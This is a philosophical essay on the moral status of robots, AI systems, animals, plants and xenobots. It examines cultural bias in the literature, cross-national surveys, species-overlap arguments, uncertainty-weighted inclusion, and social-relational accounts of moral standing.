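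The result is different for an account based on sentience. If we replace its central premise with the Māori view, the dog's status does not change, but the river gains moral status. Here the defender does have an argument, which is the utilitarian one that a being that feels nothing has no interests. Someone who believes the river has moral status can reply that being alive, or being an ancestor, is enough. They disagree about what matters, and it would be unfair to accuse either of bias merely for holding their view.

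### Where the literature comes from

For robots and other artificial entities, we can check the complaint about sources by counting where the literature comes from. Harris and Anthis searched four academic databases and Google Scholar in August and September 2020, screened 2,692 results, and kept 294 articles, books and other items. The items came from researchers in 43 countries, but only five countries produced more than ten each, and those five accounted for about two thirds of the total. The United States produced 36 per cent, the United Kingdom 15, the Netherlands 7, Australia 5 and Germany 4. American items also received 41 per cent of the citations, even without the most cited work, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

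Part of this imbalance may come from the search terms, which were all English and so probably missed many articles in Chinese or Japanese. Institutions are also a poor measure of culture, since a Nigerian philosopher who works in Leiden counts as Dutch.

Language is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. *Social Robots*, an analysis of 5,338 publications from 1989 to 2024, lists the United States, China, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom as the most productive countries. It used Scopus, which Harris and Anthis also searched. Chinese and Japanese researchers evidently publish a lot about social robots where English-speaking reviewers can find it, but neither country is among the top five for work on robots' moral standing. Perhaps fewer of them are interested in that question. They may also discuss it in terms other than "robot rights" and "moral patient", which belong to a particular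 debate.

Newer counts do not settle the matter. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) found 9,694 publications on robot rights and moral status. The field has surely grown since 2020, though such a large difference probably also reflects a broader search. The paper's main figures are for grants and policy documents per publication, which do not show where the authors work. In a neighbouring field, *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) traced 80.5 per cent of its core articles to "WEIRD" countries, meaning Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ones. More than half came from the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. These figures suggest that the imbalance is not limited to research on moral status.

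The imbalance may have had little effect on the conclusions people reach. Harris and Anthis scored 192 items from 1 (argues forcefully against moral consideration for artificial entities) to 5 (argues forcefully in favour). The average was 3.8, though computer scientists and computer engineers averaged 2.6. They found little difference between the countries for which they had enough data. But the charge of Western bias is mostly about the countries with too few items to compare. The scores also don't record an author's premises, so they can't show whether authors share one. Two authors might both score 4, one because a future robot could suffer and the other because people might come to live with robots as neighbours.

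### Whom people in different countries include

Surveys give more direct evidence about whether people in different countries disagree. *Moral expansiveness around the world* (Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 6,665 people at universities in 36 countries, counting the United Kingdom once. Participants placed 30 items in an inner circle of moral concern, an outer circle, the fringes, or outside altogether. The items included relatives, foreigners, villains, animals with more and less developed sentience, plants and the environment. Each item scored 3 points in the inner circle and 0 outside, so totals could run from 0 to 90. The average was about 46.

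Country explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in these totals. The differences between countries were statistically significant, but most of the variation was between people in the same country. Whether a student lives in Uganda or Poland is therefore a poor guide to the size of that student's moral circle. This counts against the view that Westerners draw a small circle and everybody else draws a large one.

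The result does not show that people everywhere agree about who counts morally. A student who puts forests at the centre and leaves villains out can get the same total as a student who does the opposite, and Kirkland and colleagues say that their analysis does not reveal which entities people cared about. The list also had no category for robots or other artefacts. The samples came from universities and had an average age of about 22, and students in Nigeria and Portugal may have more in common than their grandparents did. Richer countries also supplied a disproportionate share of the samples.

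Ikari and colleagues surveyed 1,802 adults in the United States and 1,979 in Japan about the mistreatment of robots. The participants saw pictures of three humanoid robots and then judged thirteen scenes in which somebody mistreats a robot, for instance by firing a pellet gun at one in the woods. On average, the Japanese participants found this behaviour less acceptable than the Americans did, by 0.54 standard deviations. If the answers in both countries roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Japanese participant would be stricter than a randomly chosen American about 65 times in 100.

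People often explain such differences by Japanese animism, the attribution of life or a soul to objects. The survey supports this only in part. Japanese and American participants had about the same average animism scores. Within Japan, the more animistic participants were more concerned about robots (a standardised coefficient of 0.19), while in the United States they were slightly less concerned (−0.06). Ikari and colleagues left out the part of the animism scale that was closest to Shinto beliefs, because they didn't want to measure a specifically Japanese religion. That was reasonable, but it may have hidden a difference between the countries.

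Anthropocentrism seems to explain more. Americans scored higher on it, and the more anthropocentric Americans cared less about robots (−0.22). The Japanese result is hard to interpret, because the paper calls the effect negative but prints a positive coefficient of 0.06.

Even the difference between the countries does not show that more Japanese people give robots moral status. Respondents rated how acceptable each act was, but were not asked whom it wronged. Someone might object to shooting a robot because it belongs to somebody else, or because shooting it harms the shooter's character, which was Kant's objection to a man shooting his dog.

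Earlier comparisons give little support to the idea that the Japanese have a special affinity for robots. Kureha discusses four of them:

- In an online survey of seven countries, Americans had the most positive attitudes to robots.
- In a comparison of students in Japan, South Korea and the United States, the Japanese had weaker impressions of robots than the others, both good and bad.
- Japanese university teachers were more positive than American ones on a questionnaire, but not on a test of automatic associations.
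- Japanese and European students were about equally positive.

These studies do not contradict Ikari and colleagues, because a person can dislike robots and still think it wrong to shoot them. But Kureha also mentions two studies in which Japanese participants showed a stronger preference for humanoid robots, and the pictures in the newer survey were all of humanoids. Ikari and colleagues chose robots that had made similar impressions on Japanese and Western participants in earlier work, which makes it less likely that this preference explains their result. The result may still not hold for robots that aren't humanoid, such as robot vacuum cleaners.

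Much of the other evidence comes from Americans alone. *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* reports a survey of 300 adults in the United States, and the Sentience Institute, an American research group, weighted the results of its AIMS survey on AI and moral concern to match the US census. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz noticed that all the participants in earlier work on how people blame robots in moral dilemmas had been American, and they ran two experiments to compare Americans with Japanese people. Research on whom people include may describe Americans very well, but it needs the same kind of check before anyone treats its results as facts about human beings in general.

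More surveys would not tell us who has moral status. If everyone in Japan came to believe that shooting a robot is wrong, the robot would not feel any more than it did before. If nobody in the world cared about fish, fish could still be in pain. (An account on which people's attitudes create moral status would treat the survey results as more important, which is one reason to be careful with such accounts.)

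Surveys can check the factual claims that philosophers make in passing. A philosopher who defends a theory by appealing to a judgement that "we" all share is predicting what people will say, and so is a critic who says that the Japanese, or non-Western people generally, see things differently.

### Does it matter where a theory comes from?

Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is the genetic fallacy, and a philosopher accused of Western bias is entitled to say so. Germ theory, for example, came largely from European laboratories, but it explains cholera infections everywhere. It is equally bad reasoning to treat a view as more likely to be true because it is ancient and comes from Asia.

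But origins affect how much we can learn from agreement. Ten people who watched an accident from different windows are better evidence than ten people who heard about it from the same neighbour. If the philosophers who find a theory intuitive studied in the same few departments and cite the same few authors, their agreement is weaker evidence for the same reason. The figures from Harris and Anthis make this a reasonable worry about the literature on robots. It matters much less when a theory rests on an independent argument.

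Another objection is that the test leads to relativism, the view that moral claims are true only for the cultures that accept them. Almost every moral premise has been rejected by somebody, including the premise that the suffering of slaves matters. If rejection by another tradition were enough to discredit a premise, we would have almost none left. Relativism would also undermine the charge of Western bias, because "it is wrong to impose your values on others" would be true only for cultures that accept it.

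The replacement test avoids this as long as a tradition's rejection of a premise is treated only as a reason to question it. Those who defend the premise and those who reject it must then both argue for their positions, and either side's argument can fail.

Coeckelbergh looks for a middle position between relativism and universalism. He writes about global rules for AI and expressly sets aside whether AI itself has moral standing, but the same problem comes up. Policymakers who want a common basis for such rules usually choose human rights. Coeckelbergh agrees with the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong that they give too little weight to culture, because Western countries often shape the human rights agenda and individual rights may seem less important to people who put the community first. But he also warns against using cultural differences as an excuse for having no common ethics.

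A universalist could reply that people everywhere have many of the same needs. The theologian Hans Küng, for example, proposed a minimal global ethic of human dignity, human rights, solidarity and peace. But people can agree on a word such as "dignity" without agreeing on much else. Coeckelbergh cites work showing that people have appealed to dignity both to defend care robots for the elderly and to oppose them.

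He prefers the ethical pluralism of Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro, two philosophers of information technology. On this view, cultures can share some core values while interpreting and applying them differently, and they discover the common ground through continuing dialogue rather than fixing it in advance. He argues that relativism gives us no basis for criticising another culture, and that a rigid universalism risks becoming a kind of colonialism.

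Dialogue is better than letting one side set the rules, but it is a strange way to settle moral status, because someone first has to decide who takes part. Pigs and rivers can't take part, and the humans who do might agree to exclude them from moral consideration. Coeckelbergh wants a global ethics to include animals and the environment, and he describes human-centred ethics as another form of ethical imperialism. If a fair dialogue among all the world's cultures favoured human-centred ethics, he would have to reject either the result or the method.

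Dialogue is not culturally neutral either. Coeckelbergh asks for a process that is open, participatory and democratic, and a tradition that relies on religious authority might refuse it. He would then have to argue for those values, as he would for any other disputed premise. He also doubts that such a dialogue is possible in the present political climate, and suggests that countries might instead accept minimal rules out of self-interest, to avoid conflict. This may be more realistic, but such bargains protect those who have something to bargain with, so babies and animals would depend on the goodwill of others.

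### Which West, and whose Japan?

"The West," "Africa" and "the East" each cover a range of views. "The West" includes both Kant and the deep ecologist Næss. Metz and Ifeanyi Menkiti both draw on African thought but give different accounts of what personhood and moral status require.

Kureha similarly complains that writers who praise the Japanese attitude to robots don't explain whether "the Japanese" include the people of Okinawa and Hokkaido, whose cultures developed separately, or foreigners living in Japan. Writers who emphasise Shinto contrast Japan with the West, while those who emphasise Buddhism contrast East Asia with Western Europe. Coeckelbergh, too, groups Māori, Aboriginal Australian, Ojibwe, Inuit and Amazonian views as relational alternatives to Western individualism, although he adds that some Western views are also relational.

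The solution is to say exactly who holds the premise. Readers can check a claim such as "Kant believed this, and these Māori authors deny it". It is less dramatic than a charge against a whole civilisation, but much harder to dismiss by citing one European who disagreed with Kant.

Saying exactly where a premise comes from also makes it harder to borrow only the convenient parts of a tradition. For example, someone could cite Paro's entry in the household register as evidence that Japanese culture is generous to robots, without mentioning whom the register excludes. Kureha, drawing on the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, points out that the entry names Paro's Japanese developer as its father, and that even long-term foreign residents cannot have such an entry unless they become citizens. Robertson took this as a sign that the important line is between what belongs to the Japanese nation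 and what doesn't, whether human or robot. The charge of Western bias can also be used to avoid an argument and not only to start one. Robertson reported that Japanese roboticists repeatedly cut short her questions about women and work by saying that this was a Western way of thinking.

Anyone who borrows a premise should apply it to every case, including the embarrassing ones. For example, a philosopher who cites the register to support Paro's moral status also has to say what it implies about the moral status of the foreign nurse who looks after Paro's owner.

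## How an account is tested for inclusiveness

A theory of moral status is underinclusive if it leaves out a being that ought to count, and overinclusive if it admits things that ought not to. The household register in Nanto would be both if it were a theory of moral status, because it leaves out the foreign nurse and lists a robot seal. "Inclusive" sounds like praise, so it is easy to forget to check whether a theory admits too much.

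### Too few and too many

Testing a theory of moral status for inclusiveness means looking for a being that plainly has moral status but lacks the feature the theory bases it on, and for a thing that has the feature but plainly lacks moral status. For example, a theory that bases moral status on the ability to make promises excludes babies, and one that bases it on having a temperature includes rocks.

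A critic who faults a theory for leaving out trees has assumed that trees have moral status, which may be the question in dispute. A fair test therefore starts with cases on which both sides agree, such as that babies have moral status and refrigerators don't. This limits what the test can settle, since most theories get those cases right, either as first stated or after their defenders revised them.

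In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Jeff Sebo gives a reason to lean towards inclusion in disputed cases. Our intuitions may overvalue whatever traits humans happen to have, and he thinks past generations more often excluded too many beings than too few. That seems right about slaves, women and animals. But people have also given food, money and sometimes other people's lives to gods and spirits. If these beings did not exist, this was harmful overinclusion.

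An account that grants moral status to a few things that lack it wastes some concern, but an account that grants it to everything has a different problem, dilution. If everything has equal moral status, every action wrongs something, and we have no way to choose between actions. The usual reply is that everything counts but some things count far more than others. That may be true, but then all the guidance comes from the weights, and we learn very little from knowing that an account includes rocks.

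Inclusiveness about who counts also differs from inclusiveness about who takes part in the debate. The global dialogue that Coeckelbergh wants could still produce an account that excludes pigs, while a theorist working alone could write one that includes them. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has proposed that panels of ordinary citizens decide which precautions to take for animals that may be sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, expect such panels to favour humans, and they consider giving each species seats according to its numbers, its likelihood of sentience and its degree of sentience. If insects had a 10 per cent chance of having a millionth of human sentience, they would get about a hundred seats for every human seat, though humans would have to fill those seats on their behalf.

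### The argument from species overlap

The best-known test for underinclusion compares a pig with a human whose mental capacities are no greater than the pig's. Philosophers long called it the argument from marginal cases. Many now prefer "species overlap", since no human being is marginal. One version goes like this:

1. Some humans have no mental capacity that a pig lacks.
2. Killing these humans for food would gravely wrong them.
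3. If an act gravely wrongs one being but not another, there must be a morally relevant difference between the two.
4. A difference of species is not, in itself, morally relevant.
5. There is no other relevant difference between these humans and the pig.

Killing the pig for food would therefore gravely wrong the pig.

Premise 3 requires only consistency. Premise 4 is the charge of speciesism, which Williams and others dispute. Premise 2 seems the safest, but someone who is certain that we may eat pigs could reject it, because the other premises show only that the human and the pig have the same moral status. Advocates for animals rely on hardly anyone being willing to do that.

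Most replies concern premise 5. One might appeal to potential, since a newborn baby will probably develop capacities that no pig will ever have, but this doesn't apply to a human whose impairment is permanent. Tibor Machan appealed to what is normal for a kind of being. He argued that a broken chair is still a chair, and a human who cannot reason still belongs to a kind that can. James Rachels answered that, by this reasoning, a university should reject a chimpanzee that had learned to read and write, because reading isn't normal for chimpanzees. Metz points to another difference, the capacity for relationship with other humans.

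The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, objects to how philosophers use people like Sesha in premise 1. She says they describe such people without knowing any, and thinks anyone who uses a group as an example has a responsibility to learn about it. She also finds the comparison with animals degrading, and dangerous to people who have often suffered neglect and abuse. She denies that moral status depends on a list of capacities. In her view, Sesha, like everyone else, is "some mother's child" and has her place among humans through relationships of care.

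Kittay's complaint about ignorance is serious, and it may show that premise 1 doesn't apply to many of the people philosophers had in mind. The argument needs only one human who fits, but a philosopher who cannot confidently describe such a person should admit that the case is hypothetical. The danger of the comparison is a good reason to put the question differently, for example by asking what other people would owe *you* if an injury left you with the abilities of a pig, but it doesn't make any premise false. Kittay's own account of status is harder to use against the argument, because a pig is also some mother's child, and she would need to explain why only human mothering matters.

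Species overlap causes the most trouble for theories based on rational agency, which must either exclude some humans or base moral status on something broader. It also causes some trouble for theories based on sentience. A permanently unconscious human feels nothing, so on these theories any pig has a stronger claim to moral status. Defenders can point to the wishes of the family, or of the person before losing consciousness, but these do not give the unconscious human the same status as everyone else.

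### From sentience to life, and on to everything

When a theory leaves something out, the obvious remedy is to base moral status on a property that more things have. Replacing reason with sentience extended moral status to babies and pigs. In 1978 the environmental philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster replaced sentience with life. According to Ladak's *What would qualify an artificial intelligence for moral standing?* (2023), Goodpaster thought it natural to say that plants have interests, such as staying alive. He also argued that life is more fundamental than sentience, because sentience is an adaptation that helps organisms avoid threats to their lives.

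The advantage is that a forest can matter even if nothing in it feels anything. Ladak recounts a thought experiment by Donald Scherer about two planets that nobody on Earth will ever know about. Lifeless has only rocks and weather, while Flora has plants that depend on each other and on the planet's conditions. Scherer thinks that, of the two, only what happens on Flora matters. Many people will agree, but as with the last man, this may show only that living things have value, not that we can wrong them.

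Goodpaster's argument about adaptation is weaker. Friendship presumably also evolved because it helped our ancestors eat and survive, but this does not mean that eating matters more than friendship.

If being alive is enough for moral status, as Goodpaster holds, we owe something to every lettuce and to the bacteria in our throats, which seems absurd. Goodpaster separates whether something counts from how much it counts, and sentience may still affect the second. His view also has to explain why a car doesn't have interests, since keeping it in a garage overnight is good for it. Ladak cites Raffaele Rodogno's answer that the garage helps the car to be a good car, whereas water contributes to a plant's own welfare. This sounds right, but it assumes that a plant has a welfare and a car doesn't, which is what needed explaining.

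In 1993, Thomas Birch objected to the search for an entry requirement. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj recall in *Consider the Xenobot* that he described the circle of moral consideration as a club and criticised its exclusivity. He proposed universal consideration, which means paying attention to things of every sort to find out what, if anything, we owe them. Nobody could then dismiss a fish or a fungus without looking at it first. Taken to an extreme, this approach would require a conscientious person to examine every pebble on a beach. It also still needs an entry requirement, because we can't conclude that we owe a pebble nothing without some idea of what we were looking for.

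Luciano Floridi's "information ethics" has the broadest criterion for moral standing, since everything that exists carries information and therefore qualifies. Floridi holds that entropy, by which he means the loss or decay of information, is bad for informational things, and that we should increase the quantity, quality and variety of information in the world. Unlike Goodpaster's view, this clearly includes a sentient computer that is not alive, and Floridi regards it as maximally impartial. Ladak objects that it also includes rocks. One might also object that it includes a hard disk full of spam, which contains a great deal of information but is not wrong to delete. Floridi could reply that spam lowers the quality of the world's information as a whole, but then quality, rather than mere existence, would determine what we should do.

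Warren's theory instead uses several grounds for moral status, so no single ground has to cover everything that counts. A tree can count for something because it is alive, a pig for more because it can also suffer, and a person for more still. Status that people confer, as with Uluru, is harder for the theory to handle, because a man might worship his car. Warren asks us to respect other people's attributions of status only where this is feasible and morally permissible, which would stop the car from outranking a child, but perhaps not from counting at all. If a theorist may also add a principle whenever a counterexample turns up, the theory can always pass the test for inclusiveness, so passing it is not much of an achievement.

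### Artefacts

Robots and software make the problem harder because they can separate features that usually come together in animals. A machine might reason brilliantly and feel nothing. Ladak reviews nine features that might qualify an artificial intelligence for moral standing, asking only whether it counts at all and not how much. His main objections, with a few obvious additions, fall on different sides:

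| Ground | What it may wrongly leave out | What it may wrongly let in |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Living things and intelligent machines without feelings | Little that anyone disputes |
| Consciousness | Unconscious machines with goals | A being that only ever sees blue |
| Cognition | Babies and most animals, if the bar is high | Planners to whom nothing matters, if it is low |
| Life | Sentient machines | Plants |
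| Information | Nothing | Rocks |
| Relations | Beings that cannot respond to care, on one version | Whatever people become attached to |
| Behaviour | Beings that act unlike any we already accept | Convincing imitations |
| Potential | Beings whose impairment is permanent | GPT-3, an early language model, if engineers could have upgraded it |
| Class membership | Gifted members of an ungifted class | Simple programs in the same class as sophisticated ones |

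Ladak accepts that sentience is enough for moral standing, and asks whether it is also necessary. His answer relies on the idea that a being should count if it has interests that *matter to it*, which requires both an interest and a subject. Plants may have something like goals, but there is probably no subject to whom these matter. The being that only sees blue is a subject, but wants nothing. A pig meets both requirements, as do the "Vulcans" imagined by the philosopher David Chalmers. These creatures are conscious and have desires, but never feel pleasure or pain. Chalmers thinks it would clearly be wrong to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. If he is right, an AI like a Vulcan would count without being sentient.

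Ladak is less sure about machines that have goals but no consciousness. Kagan asks us to imagine a civilisation of robots with complex plans and no experiences. A scientist captures one to dissect it, and its mother begs him to stop. Kagan thinks going ahead would be "morally horrendous". But Ladak points out that the story is so emotional that we cannot tell whether we are responding to the robot's plans. A fairer version would leave out the mother and describe a machine that schedules its own repairs.

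The other cases on this side share the weakness that their victims are sentient. Erica Neely argues that stepping on the feet of people who cannot feel physical pain still harms them because they don't want it. Ladak thinks that a person whose partner cheats on them is harmed even if they never find out. Both examples are persuasive evidence that a being with feelings can suffer a harm it doesn't feel, but they don't show that a being that has never felt anything can be harmed.

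An account based on goals can also include too much. Ladak uses a chess program to show that something can have a goal without having feelings about it. If goals alone were enough, the chess program would have moral status. He therefore requires preferences and goals that are "sufficiently cognitively complex", which raises the question of how much complexity is sufficient. Although he finds a strong case for including some non-sentient AIs, he gives the highest probability to the view that all and only sentient beings qualify.

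The philosopher Parisa Moosavi would exclude nearly all of these machines at an earlier stage. In *Will intelligent machines become moral patients?*, she argues that a moral patient must at least have a good of its own, and that ordinary artefacts have none. What we call good for a toaster is what makes it useful to us. Machine learning lets a system get better at a task, but in her view this brings it no closer to having a good of its own. She accepts that an intelligent machine could in principle be a moral patient, but sees no good reason to expect it.

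Something made for a purpose can still have a good of its own. Farmers bred sheepdogs to herd sheep, but a sheepdog can be ill or miserable whatever the farmer wants. Moosavi could fairly reply that the dog has a good of its own because it is a living animal, not because its breeders gave it a job. She and Ladak disagree about whether having goals is enough for things to go well or badly for a machine, as Ladak thinks it might be.

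Xenobots complicate the argument because they are artefacts made of living cells. A computer program generates many designs and selects those that perform a task best, and researchers then build these designs from the stem cells of African clawed frog embryos. Xenobots can move through water, heal after damage and behave as a group. In a 2021 version, clusters of cells broke away and formed copies. A strict environmental ethicist might require that a being be an individual, be alive, pursue biological goals and have come into existence without human intervention. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj chose the xenobot as an example because it arguably meets all of these requirements except the last.

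We can test the last requirement by changing only the origin. Suppose an identical clump of frog cells formed by accident in a pond. If that clump has moral status, it is hard to see why the one made in the laboratory shouldn't. Children conceived by in vitro fertilisation also owe their existence to technology, and we don't think this lowers their moral status. So anyone who grounds moral status in life will probably have to grant it to some artefacts.

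Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj grant a xenobot moral consideration because it exists as a concrete individual that others can damage or destroy. They prefer this basis to one that depends on whether the xenobot is alive. They say we must then consider all its traits, including its ability to heal and copy itself. They conclude that it is wrong, without justification, to prevent xenobots from exercising their capacities.

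This makes the xenobot less useful as an example, because a refrigerator also exists and is easy to damage. In earlier work, Hoły-Łuczaj extended moral consideration to physical artefacts generally but excluded digital ones, on the ground that nobody can compromise their physical integrity. The theory would then include a toaster but exclude a suffering computer program, making it both too broad and too narrow. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj also set aside how much weight a xenobot's interests should have, so a researcher who wants to empty a dish of xenobots knows that she needs a justification but not how strong it has to be.

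### Beings that only might count

Sebo thinks we should include some beings before we know whether they qualify, because we are uncertain both which feature grounds moral status and which beings have it. He argues that if you are 90 per cent confident in a theory that permits a killing and 10 per cent confident in one that forbids it, you shouldn't simply proceed as if the killing were permissible. He proposes considering every being that has a non-negligible chance of mattering, and giving priority to those more likely to matter, other things being equal. This is meant to guard against both treating someone as an object and treating an object as someone, though he thinks the first error is worse.

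The proposal covers a great many creatures. Sebo is very unsure whether insects are sentient. Some mantids keep mating while their partner eats them, which suggests that they feel little, but flies seem to benefit from human antidepressants. He gives both plants and nematodes, which are tiny worms with a few hundred neurons, a low but non-zero chance of being sentient. In the chapter, he writes of quintillions of beings. In a Prindle Institute (2025) interview about his book *The Moral Circle*, the host put the number at septillions, a million times as many.

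After deciding whom to consider, we still have to decide what to do for them. One method is to multiply the value at stake by the probability that the being counts. Ladak gives an example in which you are 70 per cent confident that only sentient beings count, and 30 per cent confident that a certain non-sentient AI counts too. Damaging the AI is worth +1 on the first view and −10 on the second, while leaving it alone is worth −1 on the first and 0 on the second. The expected value of damaging it is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3, and of leaving it alone 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0 = −0.7. By this method you should leave it alone, even though you think it probably doesn't count. But this result depends on the invented −10. If the harm were smaller than about 4.7, damaging the AI would have the higher expected value.

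The method has a further difficulty when there are many possible patients. Suppose, for illustration, that a company runs a million AI systems, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being a moral patient. The expected number of patients is 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000. If the chances are independent, the true number will almost certainly be within a few hundred of that. But if all the systems are copies of one design, and the only question is whether that design can be sentient, the chances are linked, so there is a 99 per cent chance that the company has no patients and a 1 per cent chance that it has a million.

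The average is the same in both cases. If the chances are independent, setting aside enough resources for 10,000 patients is about right, though the company won't know which patients will need them. If the chances are linked, that amount is certain to be wrong, because either all of it will be wasted or it will be a hundredth of what is needed.

Ignoring small chances of moral status can exclude many moral patients. Ladak mentions 5 per cent as a possible threshold for taking a proposed ground of moral standing seriously. Suppose someone applied the same threshold to each of a million systems that independently had a 1 per cent chance of being a moral patient. They would ignore every system, even though there would almost certainly be about 10,000 patients among them. Whether a chance is "non-negligible" should therefore depend on the number of systems as well as the probability for each,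 which makes very large populations hard to ignore even when the individual chances are very small.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong make this point against Sebo, whose book has a chapter called "If You Might Matter, We Should Assume You Do". They doubt that he means the title literally. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a harm is too small to justify assuming that it will occur. Some possible harms also exclude each other, so we can't assume all of them. For example, the same victim can't both die now and feel pain later.

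They also combine several views that Sebo treats as serious possibilities: that insects are moral patients, that all moral patients have an equal stake in life, and that the welfare of different patients adds up. If all these views are true and a runaway trolley could hit either a human stranger or two ants, you should apparently send it towards the stranger, and if bacteria also have an equal stake in life, taking antibiotics is monstrous.

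Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong concede that several views can each be a serious possibility without their combination being one. If each of the three views had a 20 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three were true would be only 0.8 per cent. That is low enough to favour saving the stranger over two ants, but with ten million ants on the track, the expected number of moral patients equal to the stranger would still be 80,000.

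Sebo replies that we know more about how to help a nearby human than an insect, that we have special relationships with some humans, and that we cannot help anyone for long if we neglect ourselves. He writes that he shouldn't devote his life to caring for the microbes in his body. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find the basis for this unclear, since he also says that our moral faculties are outdated. They wonder whether his principles would allow a world in which humans live modestly as janitors for server farms that have a 1 per cent chance of hosting a hundred trillion happy AI minds. This is a vastly larger version of the linked case. The expected number of happy minds is a trillion, more than a hundred times the number of living humans, but there is a 99 per cent chance that the servers host no minds.

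Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue only that if certain ethical principles are correct, humanity deserves far less priority than it gets. One of them is tempted to accept the conclusion, and the other would rather replace or qualify the principles.

The first claim to question is that all moral patients have an equal stake in life. Sebo's rule about whom to consider doesn't require this claim, and without it two ants need not outweigh a stranger. Kagan, for instance, thinks that an elephant's suffering matters more than an equal amount of a mouse's because the elephant has higher moral status. But, as Clarke and Savulescu pointed out, ranking by mental capacities allows for beings with higher status than humans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it "suspiciously self-serving" to suppose that humans are just above the highest threshold.

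### Who gets the attention

In *Robot Rights? Let's Talk About Human Welfare Instead* (2020), Birhane and van Dijk dismiss robot rights as a first-world problem and make two claims that need separate answers. They argue that robots are not the kind of thing that could have rights, because people make them and use them to act on the world and each other. They also argue that the debate diverts attention from biased systems, lost privacy and the exploitation of the workers these systems rely on. These harms fall hardest on people whom society already treats as if they counted for less.

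The claim that debate about robots diverts attention from exploited workers could be true even if some robots have moral status. It concerns how people spend their time, so it counts more against a conference programme or a research budget than against a theory. It also needs evidence that people who write about robots would otherwise write about exploited workers. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj defend the debate by arguing that, without it, legislators and corporations will settle the future. Birhane and van Dijk have a good answer, which is that corporations might welcome discussion of a machine's rights if it distracts people from its maker's responsibilities.

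In 2021 Andrea Owe and Seth Baum examined how far work on AI ethics valued nonhumans for their own sake. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that they found no attention to nonhumans in 76 of 84 sets of AI ethics principles (about 90 per cent), 40 of 45 projects to develop artificial general intelligence, 38 of 44 chapters in an Oxford handbook on the ethics of AI, and 13 of 17 chapters in another anthology.

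These figures are history, and they can't tell us what newer principles contain. But they do make it unlikely that concern for robots had crowded humans out of official statements at the time, since most of those statements mentioned no nonhumans at all. In the two books, the only nonhumans to receive dedicated attention were AI systems themselves. If anyone had reason to complain of diversion there, it was the animals. (The following year, Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Nonhuman Value*, surveyed theories on which both natural and artificial nonhumans are valuable for their own sake.)

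In a summary with the same title as the audit, Owe (2021) counts neglect, as well as active denial, as a failure to give moral consideration. But leaving animals out of a document doesn't necessarily deny that they matter, and a code of conduct for software that screens loan applications may have little reason to mention fish. Owe's example of a better statement is the Montréal Declaration, under which AI must permit the growth of "the well-being of all sentient beings". She would go further and make the flourishing of sentient life and the natural environment the main objective of AI. That would include far more beings than the usual references to "humanity", but a developer whose data centre needs water from a marsh would still have to decide how much weight to give the frogs living there.

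## Social-relational accounts under the three tests

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel believe that most philosophers determine moral status in the wrong order. Those philosophers pick a property, such as sentience, check whether a being, such as a frog, has it, and then decide how to treat that being. On the social-relational account, people first respond to a being they meet, and its moral status arises from that encounter.

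### From encounter to status

Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, sets out the usual method of deciding moral status as an argument: anything with a certain property has moral status, this entity has the property, so it has moral status. He doubts both premises because we can't observe another being's inner states directly, and we have no "Book of Values" to look up which property matters. Gunkel adds that philosophers who name the same property often mean different things by it. Barrow (2022), in *Thinking unwise*, gives the example of autonomy. Some writers call a system autonomous if it can change its state without outside prompting, while others also require it to perceive its surroundings and learn.

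Coeckelbergh's other starting point is a gap between what people think about robots and what they do with them. People who own Pleo, a robot dinosaur, or look after Paro, a robot seal, usually know that it is a machine. Yet they stroke it, talk to it as they would to a baby and take care that it doesn't fall. A defender of the usual method has to call this behaviour a mistake, and Coeckelbergh thinks that doing so explains nothing about it.

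Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025) claim in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* that we always decide who matters first and then "find" the properties that justify our decision. On this view, a family would take in a puppy first and talk about its feelings afterwards.

Gunkel takes the idea of the encounter from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics begins when another person's face makes a demand on me, before I know what that person is like. Levinas meant human faces, but Gunkel holds that "anything might take on a face". Coeckelbergh puts more weight on language and culture, which shape how a being appears to us before we meet it. He thinks that declaring a being's moral status helps to create that status, roughly as a registrar's words help to create a marriage.

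The doubts about properties are reasonable but don't lead to this conclusion. A doctor may be unable to tell whether an unconscious patient is in pain, but the patient's pain doesn't depend on how the doctor responds. The claim that people respond first is psychological and probably often true. Sven Nyholm, a philosopher whom Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote, accepts most of it but still thinks mental properties help determine which treatment is appropriate.

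Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that Western ethics usually derives what we ought to do from what is the case, and that they reverse this. But a family's relationship with its robot is also a fact. If the robot's moral status follows from that fact, they too have derived an "ought" from an "is". They could avoid the problem by claiming only to describe how communities come to ascribe status, which Coeckelbergh calls a kind of "meta-ethics". The account is quite plausible as a description, but it would then be compatible with Singer's view that sentience determines who has moral status. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh go further and say that a robot's role in human society should determine its standing.

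### Human responses at the centre

The social-relational account easily passes the species swap because it mentions no species, and a friendly Martian could form relationships as well as a human could. Sætra grants that it takes us past "human chauvinism", but his first objection is that human responses still confer all the status. He therefore classes the account as axiological anthropocentrism, and calls it "neo-anthropocentrism" because its supporters offer it as a cure for the old kind. Gunkel had himself criticised another proposal about robots as anthropocentric because it made everything depend on how "we" see things.

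Sætra also finds these relationships oddly one-sided. In the ethics of care, both parties normally contribute to a relationship, but nothing that happens inside the robot makes any difference, so the "relationship" may amount to one person's attitude.

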